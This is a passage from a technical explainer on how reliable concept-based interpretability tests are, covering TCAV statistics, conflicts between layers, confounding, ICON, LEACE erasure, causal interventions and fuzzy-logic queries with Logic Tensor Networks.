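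The reruns also aren't independent, because they share the same positives. Suppose that changing the negatives typically moves the score by 0.1 and changing the positives moves it by 0.05. After 500 reruns, the negatives contribute only 0.1/√500 = 0.0045 to the uncertainty of the average, while the positives still contribute 0.05. The t-test includes only the uncertainty from the negatives, so an average of 0.6 would have a test statistic of 22, although it is only about two standard errors from 0.5 when the uncertainty from the positives is included.

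Nicolson and colleagues compare the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which helps when the average random score isn't 0.5. But they make each random CAV from a pair of random image sets, so these CAVs share images too. Thirty sets give 435 possible pairs, and each set appears in 29 of them.

The t-test may still be useful for rejecting concepts whose scores vary too much between sets of negatives, but passing it is weak evidence that a concept matters. Pfau and colleagues found that the scores of vectors trained on shuffled labels don't follow a normal distribution, so the permutation test they propose, which doesn't assume one, is a better choice. To save time, they stop the test as soon as the concept can no longer pass. With 500 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, for example, the test can stop once 25 vectors trained on shuffled labels have scored at least as far from 0.5 as the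 concept.

α-TCAV needs a comparison of this kind as well. If every image has the same gradient, as happens in some final layers, every image also casts the same vote. With κ = 1, a CAV trained on two random sets could then score anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and would reach 0.9 or more one time in ten.

A permutation test doesn't show how much the score would change with other examples of the concept. To estimate that, a tester can repeatedly resample the positives and negatives and report the range of scores along with the p-value.

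### When layers disagree

A CAV belongs to one layer, so testing another layer requires a new CAV, which may give a different answer. Nicolson and colleagues define when two such vectors are equivalent. Let f be the computation that turns the activations a₁ of an earlier layer into the activations a₂ of a later one. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every input,

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂.

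Adding v₁ in the earlier layer then has the same effect on the rest of the network as adding v₂ in the later one.

For this to hold, adding v₁ must shift the later activations by the same amount for every image. A linear function f(a) = Ma + b meets this condition, because the shift is always Mv₁. But most networks apply nonlinear functions between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose v₁ adds 1 to a single activation. The ReLU output then rises by 1 if the activation was 2, by 0.5 if it was −0.5, and not at all if it was −3, so no single v₂ can match all three shifts.

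More generally, Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistent vectors exist only if f is the sum of a non-zero linear function and a function that repeats with period v₁. They think a network is unlikely to learn a function that repeats exactly along a CAV.

TCAV scores can still agree when the vectors are inconsistent in this sense. A small step along v₁ moves the later activations by about Jv₁, where J is the matrix of f's derivatives for that image. If g₂ is the gradient at the later layer, the image's sensitivity is g₂ · Jv₁ in the earlier layer and g₂ · v₂ in the later one. The two scores will be similar as long as these two sensitivities have the same sign as each other for most images.

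Nicolson and colleagues measured the inconsistency as the distance between f(a₁ + v₁) and a₂ + v₂, using small steps. For "striped" in ResNet-50, the distance was smaller for ordinary CAVs than for random vectors, but it stayed above zero even when they optimised v₂ to minimise it. They suspect that CAVs in different layers represent different parts of a concept. When they generated images to match the CAV for "car", the images for early layers showed box-like shapes, and those for later layers showed recognisable sections of cars.

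The TCAV scores also sometimes conflicted between layers. In a network trained on the synthetic Elements images, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Nothing in the class's definition explains a positive influence, yet the shape probes were more than 93 per cent accurate in every layer tested. In ResNet-50, "striped" had a positive influence on the classes "tiger" and "leopard" in one late layer, while the scores in earlier layers suggested no sensitivity. The stripe probes were more than 96 per cent accurate in all of these layers, so probe accuracy can't be used to decide which layer's score to trust.

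To find out how common such conflicts are, they calculated

|2 × (share of layers scoring above the random average − 0.5)|.

This measure is 1 if all the layers fall on the same side of the random average and 0 if they split evenly. It is 0.5 if six of eight layers are above the random average. The measure averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of 16 concepts and 6 classes in ResNet-50. Eight independent coin tosses would average 0.27, so the layers agreed far more often than they would by chance. But the measure was 0.5 or lower for 23 per cent of the combinations in Elements and 14 per cent in ResNet-50.

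Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. They exclude layers where the probe is less than 90 per cent accurate, and layers followed only by linear computations, because a single CAV can score only 0 or 1 there. Choosing the layers before seeing any scores prevents a tester from picking the most convenient result. Pfau and colleagues, for example, used five layers spaced evenly through the network.

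Testing more layers also requires more shuffles in the permutation test. With 500 shuffles, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.002. Testing ten concepts in five layers lowers the corrected threshold from 0.05 to 0.001, so a concept would fail if even one shuffled vector matched its score.

If the layers disagree, a tester should report the probe accuracy, the score with its range, and the random average for each layer. Averaging the scores across layers would hide the disagreement. The tiger finding supports the claim that the class score is sensitive to the "striped" CAV in that late layer, but not a general claim about the network. If two layers give opposite signs and their probes are about equally accurate, the result is inconclusive. Nicolson and colleagues reached that conclusion about rulers in their melanoma network, where the two probes' accuracies differed by less than one percentage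 point.

### Choosing negatives to get a result

A tester can also choose the negatives to produce a particular score. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues demonstrated this kind of manipulation on a ResNet-18 that classifies small photographs. They manipulated the CAV to push the sensitivities of three classes in chosen directions, which moved the TCAV scores towards 0 or 1. They worked directly with activations and describe the attack as a worst case. Someone limited to ordinary photographs might have less control.

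With a difference of means, any change in the negatives' average shifts the CAV by the same amount in the opposite direction. In the four-photograph example, a tester who wanted a score of 0.75 could get one by choosing negatives that average (0.28, 0.415). Averaging many runs doesn't prevent this if every run draws from the same selected pool, and α-TCAV would treat the resulting CAV as a precise estimate. A second tester can check for manipulation by repeating the test with negatives from an independent source, but only if the first tester publishes the positives, the layer and the method for computing the CAV.

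## Telling reliance on a concept from correlation with it

A TCAV score can be high, and stable across samples and layers, even for a concept that the network ignores. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, showed this with a network that classified pictures of a single red or green bar as horizontal or vertical. In one version of the dataset, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars were green, but the network learned to ignore colour. Changing a bar's colour didn't change the prediction, yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

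### Why both scores can be high

The causal graph for this case has arrows from orientation and colour to the image, because both affect the pixels, and an arrow from the image to the network's output. Colour and orientation are also linked, because whoever made the dataset gave most vertical bars the same colour. Colour could affect the output only through the image, and this network doesn't respond to colour in the image. But colour still predicts the output because it is correlated with orientation, which statisticians call confounding.

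Suppose a layer has one activation for orientation (1 for vertical) and one for colour (1 for green), and the score for "vertical" is 4 × orientation − 2. A colour probe on this layer classifies every image correctly. Suppose also that the dataset has equal numbers of vertical and horizontal bars, and that 90 per cent of the green bars and 10 per cent of the red bars are vertical. Subtracting the average activations for red bars from those for green bars gives the CAV (0.8, 1). The gradient of the score is (4, 0), so the sensitivity is positive for every image and the TCAV score is 1. The grass in the earlier example had the same effect, but there the tester had made an odd choice of pictures. Here, anyone who draws red and green examples at random from the dataset will get roughly this vector.

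The probe's accuracy can also be misleading. If a later layer keeps only the orientation, a colour probe there will still be 90 per cent accurate, because it can predict "green" for every vertical bar. The right baseline is therefore the 90 per cent accuracy of guessing the colour from the class label, rather than 50 per cent.

Goyal and colleagues repeated the test with other mixtures of colours. They measured the true effect of colour by switching the bars' colour and recording the change in the network's output probability. When 60 per cent of horizontal and 40 per cent of vertical bars were red, the effect was 0 and the TCAV score was 0.76. When 99 per cent of horizontal and 1 per cent of vertical bars were red, the effect was 0.58 and the score was 1.0. The score was therefore high whether or not the network relied on colour.

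With a single concept, the tester can remove the correlation between colour and orientation by choosing equal numbers of red and green bars of each orientation. This balancing becomes impractical when there are dozens of correlated concepts and a few hundred labelled images, as is common in medicine.

### Dividing up a layer's variance

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, score all the labelled concepts together. ICON, short for "Independent Canonical Concepts", estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations goes with each concept once the others are taken into account. It works as follows:

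1. The tester records the activations for every image in the auditing dataset, along with its concept labels and its outcome, such as the correct diagnosis. Each column of numbers is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Partial least squares (PLS) finds a weighted sum of the labels and a weighted sum of the activations that have the largest possible covariance. This pair is a component. PLS subtracts what the component accounts for and repeats the search on the remainder, stopping when a new component would explain less than 1 per cent of the total squared covariance.
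3. Within each component, ICON ranks the labels by their squared weights. The top label receives all the variance it can explain in the component's activation sum, and each later label receives only what it adds.
4. ICON adds up each label's variance across components and divides by the layer's total. The variance that no label accounts for is the unexplained share, and all the shares sum to 1.

The outcome competes with the concepts for variance. In the bars example, colour would get little credit for activations that orientation explains better.

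The third step depends on a convention, because no calculation can determine which of two correlated labels to credit with the variance they share. The table compares ICON's convention with three others in two cases. Both cases have a layer with a single activation and two labels, sex and income, with a correlation of 0.5, and both omit the outcome for simplicity. In the first case, the activation depends only on sex, with a correlation of 0.8. In the second, it depends equally on both labels, which together explain 75 per cent of its variance, but sex has a very slightly larger weight in the sample.

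| Treatment of shared variance | Depends on sex only: sex, income | Depends on both: sex, income |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels get it (marginal R²) | 0.64, 0.16 | 0.56, 0.56 |
| Neither label gets it (partial R²) | 0.48, 0 | 0.19, 0.19 |
| They split it (Shapley R²) | 0.56, 0.08 | 0.38, 0.38 |
| The stronger label gets it (ICON) | 0.64, 0 | 0.56, 0.19 |

ICON gives the best answer when one concept matters and the other is only correlated with it. When both matter equally, ICON makes one look three times as important as the other, and a slightly different sample could reverse their order. Rane and colleagues chose ICON's rule to reduce false alarms when screening many concepts.

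### Testing ICON where the answer is known

In a simulation, Rane and colleagues generated images of simple shapes from a known causal graph with 100 concepts. Only 15 of the concepts affected the images, and another 60 were correlated with one of those 15. They trained 90 networks, then scored 30 concepts for each network with ICON and seven other methods, using 500 images. They defined error as the share of importance assigned to the wrong concepts.

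ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 at two internal layers, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of the other methods. At the output, partial R² did slightly better, with an error of 0.14 compared with ICON's 0.15. ICON's advantage came largely from assigning little importance to concepts that had no effect. As these concepts' correlation with a real cause rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance a linear probe assigned them grew 8 to 12 times, while the importance ICON assigned them grew by at most a fifth.

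The comparison with probes and CAVs is uneven because the true answer was a share of variance, which those methods don't try to estimate. Partial R² is a fairer comparison. At the last internal layer, it needed about 5,000 images to match ICON's accuracy, while ICON's error levelled off at about 250 images.

Thirteen of the 15 concepts that affected the images did not affect the outcome, yet they counted as important at any layer whose activations they changed. An ICON share at an internal layer therefore describes what the layer represents. The share at the output comes closer to measuring reliance. Rane and colleagues advise following a concept through the layers to see whether its share persists to the output.

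One experiment tested ICON and other methods on skin cancer classifiers. The researchers added the dark circular edge of a microscope lens to a share of the melanoma pictures, ranging from 0 to 90 per cent, and trained a network on each version of the data. To compare methods, they rescaled each method's scores to sum to 100 per cent. At the output, ICON's score for the artefact rose from about 0 to 43 per cent as the networks depended on it more. In early layers, the artefact was detectable even in the network trained without it, but that network filtered it out before the output.

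They then audited this clean network on images in which the artefact's correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the artefact less than 1 per cent in the last two layers at every level of correlation. The linear probe's figure rose with the correlation, up to 12 per cent, presumably because the probe could predict the artefact from the network's representation of melanoma. Results were similar for a second artefact, a timestamp that no network had trained on. ICON stayed below 1 per cent, while ordinary TCAV scores ranged from 0.5 to 11 per cent across similar auditing datasets.

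These experiments test for false alarms more rigorously than for missed shortcuts. When Rane and colleagues compared networks with different degrees of reliance, only 10 per cent of the melanoma pictures in the auditing dataset had the artefact. If nearly all of them had it, the diagnosis could get the larger weight and account for the variance it shared with the artefact, so a real shortcut would look like medical knowledge.

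### Two brain-scan networks

Rane and colleagues also examined networks whose true reliance on concepts was unknown. One network used brain scans of middle-aged and older adults to distinguish binge drinkers from other people, with 60 per cent accuracy. According to ICON, sex explained more of the network's output than any other concept, and binge drinking explained almost nothing further. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it ranked drinking and several health measures highly too, so its results did not show whether the network had found a sign of drinking in the brain.

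To check, the researchers retrained the network on a subset of people in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated. Accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent, close to chance. This supports ICON's result, although the smaller training set may explain some of the fall.

The other network predicted people's ages from their scans, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77 per cent of the variance in its output to true age and less than 1 per cent to the 30 other concepts combined. The linear probe ranked employment status, sex and reaction time just below age.

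The researchers tested eight concepts that either method had ranked highly. For six of them, they could build a test set with a different distribution of the concept, and the network's error never changed significantly. They also tested whether the prediction still depended on each concept once age and the other seven were known. It did for scan date, reaction time and how often the person drank alcohol, which were ICON's top three concepts after age, though each had a share of 0.4 per cent or less. Employment status, the probe's top concept, failed this second test, and the researchers couldn't build a test set with a different distribution of it. The second test is persuasive but not fully independent of ICON, because both adjust for other labels in the same kind of observational data.

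About 22 per cent of the variance in the age predictions remained unexplained. This could come from a concept that nobody had labelled or from one that the network represents nonlinearly, and ICON can't distinguish the two. In the earlier example where tigers and zebras lie in opposite corners of a plane, ICON would give "striped" no share. Rane and colleagues describe the method as observational and say that testers should confirm its findings with targeted experiments.

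### Removing a concept from the activations

The most direct experiment on a layer is to remove the concept and see whether the network does worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then projected the activations onto the directions the probe did not use. For a probe with one weight vector w of length 1, this replaces each activation vector a with a − (w · a)w. They repeated this with new probes until none could beat guessing the most common label, then fed the edited activations back into BERT.

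Removing information about 12 broad parts of speech from BERT cut its accuracy at predicting words from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent. Removing information about where phrases start barely changed accuracy, from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent, even though a probe had detected phrase starts with 85 per cent accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property affected word prediction. All these figures come from edits to the last layer, and the researchers suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

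Any edit can damage a network, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The comparison exposed a weakness in their method. For grammatical relations, such as subject and object, repeated projection removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7.1 per cent, but it also fell to 12.3 per cent when they removed random directions instead.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two methods that alter the activations less. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between that label's average activations and those of the rest. LEACE makes the smallest change, in squared distance, that gives every label the same average activations.

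| Removal method | Parts of speech: accuracy after removal | Random control | Grammatical relations: accuracy after removal | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 73.0 | 90.2 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Mean projection | 86.9 | 94.1 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| LEACE | 90.2 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 93.7 |

With repeated projection, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for grammatical relations and for a finer set of parts of speech. The other two methods always did more damage than their random controls. Their results also suggest that BERT relies on these properties much less than the original figures implied, since removing broad parts of speech lowered performance by 4 to 7 percentage points instead of 32.

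LEACE is easiest to follow when the labels are known. If the striped images average (4, 2) and an equal number of plain ones average (0, 0), the version in *LEACE* (2023) subtracts (2, 1) from every striped image and adds (2, 1) to every plain one. Both groups then average (2, 1). The more common version needs labels only for fitting. It computes

a − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (a − μ),

where μ is the average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. Multiplying by Σ^−½ puts the activations on a common, uncorrelated scale, P picks out the concept's direction on that scale, and Σ^½ reverses the rescaling. If the activations are on this scale already, LEACE amounts to removing the difference of means, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves. On the data used for fitting, no linear probe can then do better than a constant guess. A nonlinear probe still might.

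### Why removal can take too much or too little

The random control shows whether the removed directions mattered, but not whether they represent only the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use features of a correlated task even when the concept's own features would give it perfect accuracy. This happens when the task features help separate the examples nearest the boundary, because using them widens the gap between examples with the concept and examples without it.

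Suppose a network predicts a person's profession from the sign of one activation and ignores a second activation that represents gender. Because profession and gender are correlated in the training data, the gender probe has the weights (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Two people have the same profession but different genders, with activations (1, 2) and (1, −2). Removing the probe's direction changes these to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2), so the network now assigns them different professions. A tester could take the loss of accuracy as evidence that the network had relied on gender, even though it depended on gender only after the removal.

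A better estimate of the direction doesn't remove the underlying conflict. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, illustrate it with chest X-rays, where patients with a chest tube are much more likely to have a collapsed lung. Say that 80 per cent of patients with a tube have the condition, and 10 per cent of those without. Let m₁ be the average activations for images with a collapsed lung and m₀ the average for the others. If the tube made no difference among patients with the same diagnosis, the averages with and without a tube would differ by

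(0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀) − (0.1m₁ + 0.9m₀) = 0.7(m₁ − m₀).

LEACE forces this difference to zero. That requires m₁ = m₀, so a linear classifier could no longer detect the collapsed lung. If some of that signal survives, the tube must still be detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Erasing the concept across the whole dataset therefore either destroys the linear signal for the outcome or leaves some of the concept behind.

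He and colleagues found such remnants after LEACE in all four vision models they tested on 85 pairs of facial attributes, and in the X-ray data. They also introduced a version that equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with ordinary LEACE. They aimed to protect patients' privacy in shared data, but the same equation applies to tests of reliance. If accuracy falls after ordinary LEACE but not after the within-diagnosis version, the fall is probably due to lost signal for the diagnosis rather than reliance on the concept.

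### Adding or switching a concept

A tester can also move the activations towards a concept's other value instead of removing the concept. For example, they can subtract the average activations for plain images from the average for striped images, then add the difference to a plain image's activations. If the network uses that representation of stripes, its output should change as it would if the image were striped.

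Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared switching a concept's value with removing the concept in BERT. The model had to choose a singular or plural verb, as in "the boy with the keys locks the door". They edited the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and used separate probes to check whether that number had changed (completeness) and whether the number of the noun nearer the verb ("keys") had stayed the same (selectivity, in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's). They combined the two measures into a reliability score between 0 and 1.

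In the last layer, the best switching method scored 0.83, while two removal methods scored 0.46 and 0.43. The switch completely changed the subject's grammatical number, and at most settings BERT's accuracy fell from 98.6 per cent to almost zero, as expected if the model uses that number to choose the verb. In layers 1 to 9, nonlinear edits were more reliable than this linear one, but no method was reliable in every layer.

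The low scores for removal may partly reflect how Canby and colleagues measured it. They expected a probe to be completely undecided after a removal, but the subject of every English sentence has a number, so the probe had never seen a case without one. They regard this as a flaw in the idea of removing a concept, but it could equally be a flaw in using such a probe to judge removal. They also didn't test LEACE.

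Switching has a similar problem, because the edited activations may be unlike any that a real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built a small network in which such edits give a misleading result. One layer has four activations. Class A inputs produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer responds only if the first two activations add up to more than the last two, which never happens for these inputs.

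The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two activations add up to 1 and the last two to 0.5, so the silent unit responds and the network answers "A". The tester would conclude that the vector represents class A, but the network gave that answer through a unit that never responds to real members of that class.

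Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of edit, including adding an average difference, moved activations in real language models outside their usual distribution. Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, but an edit that looks harmless for one input can change the output for another. They recommend reporting how far edited activations lie from natural ones and testing edits in several contexts. *Why Fake?* (2026), a study of networks that detect faked videos and images, sets concepts to high or low values taken from the range observed in real inputs. This prevents extreme values for a single concept, but ordinary values can still be combined in a way that never occurs in real inputs.

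### Changing the input itself

Editing the image avoids this problem if the result is realistic. Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect (CaCE) as

E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)],

where f(x) is the network's output and "do" means that someone sets the concept C while leaving everything else alone. Without "do", the formula would compare images that happen to have the concept with images that don't, and correlated features would affect the result.

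The researchers could calculate the effect exactly when they controlled how the images were made. In one test, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. When the object appeared in 60 per cent of bathrooms and 40 per cent of showers, its effect on the network was 0.13, and the TCAV score was 0.72. When it appeared in 99 per cent of bathrooms and 1 per cent of showers, the effect was 0.69.

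For ordinary photographs, the tester needs a program to generate the altered image. Goyal and colleagues trained one on the same pictures as the classifier. In the 99 per cent case, pairs of images generated from scratch gave an estimate of 0.65, close to the true effect. Generating altered versions of real photographs gave only 0.35. A generator can also learn the dataset's correlations, for example adding a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. The researchers therefore suggest checking that changing the class itself has a large effect and that changing a meaningless random label has none.

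Some concepts can't be changed without changing others. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses a causal model of faces in which making a person older also makes grey hair and glasses more likely. A network that detected only glasses would therefore respond to a change in age. Age would have a real effect on the output, but this wouldn't mean that the network detects age from the face. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, let users switch concepts on and off in an image generator that accounts for correlations between features. A tester has to decide which other features should change with the concept before using such a tool.

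This decision can determine which method looks best. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated CVs, medical forum posts and interviews with nurses from explicit causal models. In the CVs, gender influenced education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender could change those too. They regenerated each text with such a change, recorded how the outputs of five language models differed, and tested how well other methods could predict these differences.

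The table shows the results for the medical posts, the only dataset on which LEACE was tested. The ordering score is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identified which of two changes had the larger effect on an output. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Ordering score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a similar real example | 0.36 | 0.75 |
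| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Asking a language model to edit the text | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Matching finds an existing text that resembles the original but differs in the concept, then compares the model's outputs for the two texts. The best version measured similarity using a network trained to predict the same outcome. Earlier work on restaurant reviews had found that edits by a language model were better than matching. In that work, people had written the reference texts by editing the originals, and a language model can imitate such edits well. LEACE's poor result suggests that the effect of erasing a concept is not a reliable estimate of what would happen if the input changed, even when the erasure works as intended.

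### Which test answers which question

| Question | Suitable test | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Can a simple classifier read the concept from this layer? | A probe, compared with controls and with guessing from the outcome | The probe reads a correlated concept |
| How much of the layer's variance goes with the concept, given the others? | ICON | A stronger label takes the shared variance, or the concept is nonlinear |
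| Does the output depend on linear information about the concept in this layer? | Erasure, overall and within each class | The erasure removes correlated information or leaves a nonlinear trace |
| How does the output respond if this layer represents the opposite value? | Switching, within the natural range of activations | The edit triggers a response that real inputs never do |
| Does the output change when the input shows the concept? | Editing the input, or matching real examples | Other features change too |

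For an audit with many candidate concepts and a few hundred labelled images, ICON is a sensible way to shorten the list. If realistic edits are possible, editing the input is then the best test of the remaining concepts, because it measures the network's response to inputs it could receive in practice.

The tests can disagree without any of them being wrong. If editing the input changes the output but erasing the concept from a layer doesn't, the network may have used the concept before that layer, or the layer may represent it nonlinearly. If adding a vector changes the output but editing the input doesn't, the vector may include a correlated concept or push the activations outside their normal range.

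## Querying concept probes with fuzzy logic

The tests described so far examine one concept at a time. A tester may also want to know how concepts combine, for example whether a network gives the label "zebra" to every horse-like animal with stripes. In logic, this is the formula ∀x: equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) → zebra(x), where ∧ means "and" and an equid is a member of the horse family. A Logic Tensor Network (LTN) can calculate how true this formula is of a set of images.

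### Turning a probe into a predicate

A linear probe's total, z = w·a + b, can be any number, but a truth value must lie between 0 and 1. The tester therefore passes the total through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), and uses the result as the truth value of stripe(x). A total of 0 becomes 0.5, and 1.39 becomes 0.8. The tester doesn't need a probe for zebra(x), because the network already turns its class scores into probabilities.

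A CAV uses only the direction of the probe's weights, but a truth value also depends on their size. Doubling w and b leaves every yes-or-no answer unchanged but raises a truth value of 0.8 to 0.94. The penalty on large weights during training therefore affects every formula that contains the probe. To check the scale, a tester can see whether about 80 per cent of the held-out images with values near 0.8 are striped.

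Wagner's doctoral thesis, *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned* (2022), extends the GoogLeNet experiment. Wagner accepts a probe as a predicate only if its accuracy is above 85 per cent. For concepts that exclude each other, Wagner replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which makes their truth values add up to 1. A softmax is a poor choice for stripes and dots, since a picture can contain both.

A softmax also makes each truth value depend on which alternatives are listed. One of Wagner's experiments used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, which can compare a picture with a written description, so no probe training was necessary. The user typed "a photo of a concrete floor", and a database of word meanings supplied alternatives such as "wooden" and "linoleum". For one picture of a factory, linoleum got 0.68 and concrete 0.32. These two values sum to almost 1, so removing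 "linoleum" from the list would have raised concrete to nearly 1.

### Calculating the truth value of a formula

The first version of LTNs left the choice of logical operators open. In 2020, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, with Samy Badreddine and Michael Spranger, recommended the operators in the table, known as product logic. In the table, a and b are the truth values of A and B, and n is the number of images.

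| Formula | Meaning | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| ¬A | not A | 1 − a |
| A ∧ B | A and B | ab |
| A ∨ B | A or B | a + b − ab |
| A → B | if A, then B | 1 − a + ab |
| ∀x: A(x) | A holds for all x | 1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)^p)^(1/p) |
| ∃x: A(x) | A holds for some x | ((1/n) Σ aᵢ^p)^(1/p) |

For a photograph with the values equid 0.9, stripe 0.8 and zebra 0.95, the "if" part of the rule has the value 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The whole rule has the value 1 − 0.72 + 0.72 × 0.95 = 0.964.

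The implication can also be written as 1 − a(1 − b), where a(1 − b) measures how badly the rule fails on an image. Here, that failure is 0.72 × 0.05 = 0.036.

The formula for "for all" averages these failures over the images and subtracts the result from 1. The exponent p is at least 1, and raising it gives the worst failures more weight. If three images have truth values of 0.964, 0.9 and 0.4, the result is 0.75 at p = 1, which is the ordinary average. It falls to 0.65 at p = 2 and 0.46 at p = 10, and approaches the lowest of the three values, 0.4, as p grows. Badreddine and colleagues suggest choosing p according to how strictly a rule should apply.

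This tolerance of exceptions is deliberate. *Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation* (2017) gives the example of a cat without a tail. One such cat makes "every cat has a tail" false in ordinary logic, but averaging truth values lets the formula mean that cats normally have tails. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which applies LTNs to records such as loan applications, still uses the table's two averaging formulas for "for all" and "exists".

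Fuzzy truth values do not always follow classical logic. If stripe(x) is 0.8, then "striped or not striped" is 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.84, although the statement is true of any image. The gap can be larger for "exists". If one image in 1,000 is certainly striped and the others certainly are not, "some image is striped" has a value of only 0.03 at p = 2, although it is true.

The symbol ∀ also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary logic. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* points out that it covers only the images supplied, while a logical statement may apply to infinitely many things. The images form a list, so duplicates count twice, and a tester can change a rule's truth value by adding more pictures of teapots.

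### The queries of GoogLeNet

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez used their four GoogLeNet probes, each trained on 150 positive and 150 negative examples, as predicates in rules about the zebra class. Such probes normally take their input from the layer just before the network's final classifier. On 3,000 ImageNet images, the rule "equid and stripe implies zebra" had a value of 0.98. The researchers interpret this to mean the network assigns any horse-like object with stripes to the zebra class.

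Wagner and d'Avila Garcez call such a result a global explanation, because it covers a whole set of images. For a local explanation, they evaluated the predicates on a picture of a quagga, an extinct animal with a striped brown coat. The equid and stripe probes both responded, and the network labelled the animal a zebra. They treated this label as behaviour that a user might want to change, and retrained the network to stop producing it. Zoologists class the quagga as a subspecies of the plains zebra, so the original label was arguably correct.

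Wagner also compared truth values with TCAV scores for three concepts in nine layers, using 30 pictures of zebras. The TCAV scores differed considerably between layers, while the truth values were stable. Wagner presents this stability as an advantage of the logical method.

But the two methods measure different things. When zebra(x) is 1, the value of zebra(x) → stripe(x) is 1 − 1 + stripe(x), so on pictures of zebras the query simply returns the stripe probe's output. If stripes are readable in every layer, that value should be stable across layers. TCAV scores measure how sensitive the network's output is to a concept, which can change from layer to layer even where the probes are accurate.

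### Rules that are true because their condition rarely holds

An implication is nearly true wherever its "if" part is false. A picture of a teapot has an equid value close to 0, so "equid and stripe implies zebra" has a value close to 1 for that picture, regardless of how the network handles zebras.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show striped horses, a network classifies none of them as zebras, and all truth values are 0 or 1 for simplicity. The rule fails on those 50 images, the only ones that could test it, but holds on the other 950. Its value is therefore 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 at p = 1 and 1 − √0.05, or about 0.78, at p = 2.

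Philosophers call a version of this problem the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a white shoe seems to support the claim that all ravens are black. In an LTN query, every shoe raises the average, even though most people feel that a shoe has nothing to do with ravens.

This makes 0.98 hard to interpret. Wagner gives p = 2 for these queries, so the squared failures over the 3,000 images add up to 3,000 × 0.02² = 1.2. One striped equid that the network clearly didn't label a zebra would produce roughly that total. Whether that is a good result depends on how many striped equids were in the sample, which Wagner and d'Avila Garcez do not report. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a sample of 3,000 images spread evenly across them would include about three zebras. If the network had missed all three,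 the rule would still have scored 0.97.

When the condition is clearly true or clearly false of each image, a reader can work out the value of the rule on the relevant images alone. It is

1 − (1 − V) ÷ c^(1/p),

where V is the value over all the images and c is the share for which the condition holds. The table applies this to a value of 0.98 at p = 2.

| Striped equids among 3,000 images | Value of the rule on those images |
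|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 0.80 |
| 300 | 0.94 |
| 1,500 | 0.97 |

Adding concepts to a rule's condition can raise the rule's value further. If every probe is undecided and gives 0.5, the condition has a value of 0.5 with one concept, 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. The rule's value is then at least 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875, even if the conclusion is completely false. A long rule may therefore have a high value because multiplying the probe values made the value of its condition small.

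### Four checks on a high value

The simplest check is to report how often the condition holds. A reader who sees "0.95 over 1,000 images, 50 of which met the condition" can tell that the result could be vacuous.

A better query leaves out the images that fail the condition. Badreddine and colleagues call this a guarded quantifier. They illustrate it with three items for which the conclusion has the values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, and the first item fails the condition. At p = 1, the ordinary implication counts the first item as 1 and gives (1 + 0.7 + 0.8) ÷ 3 = 0.83, while the guarded version omits it and gives (0.7 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.75. In the example of the 50 striped horses, the guarded value is 0.

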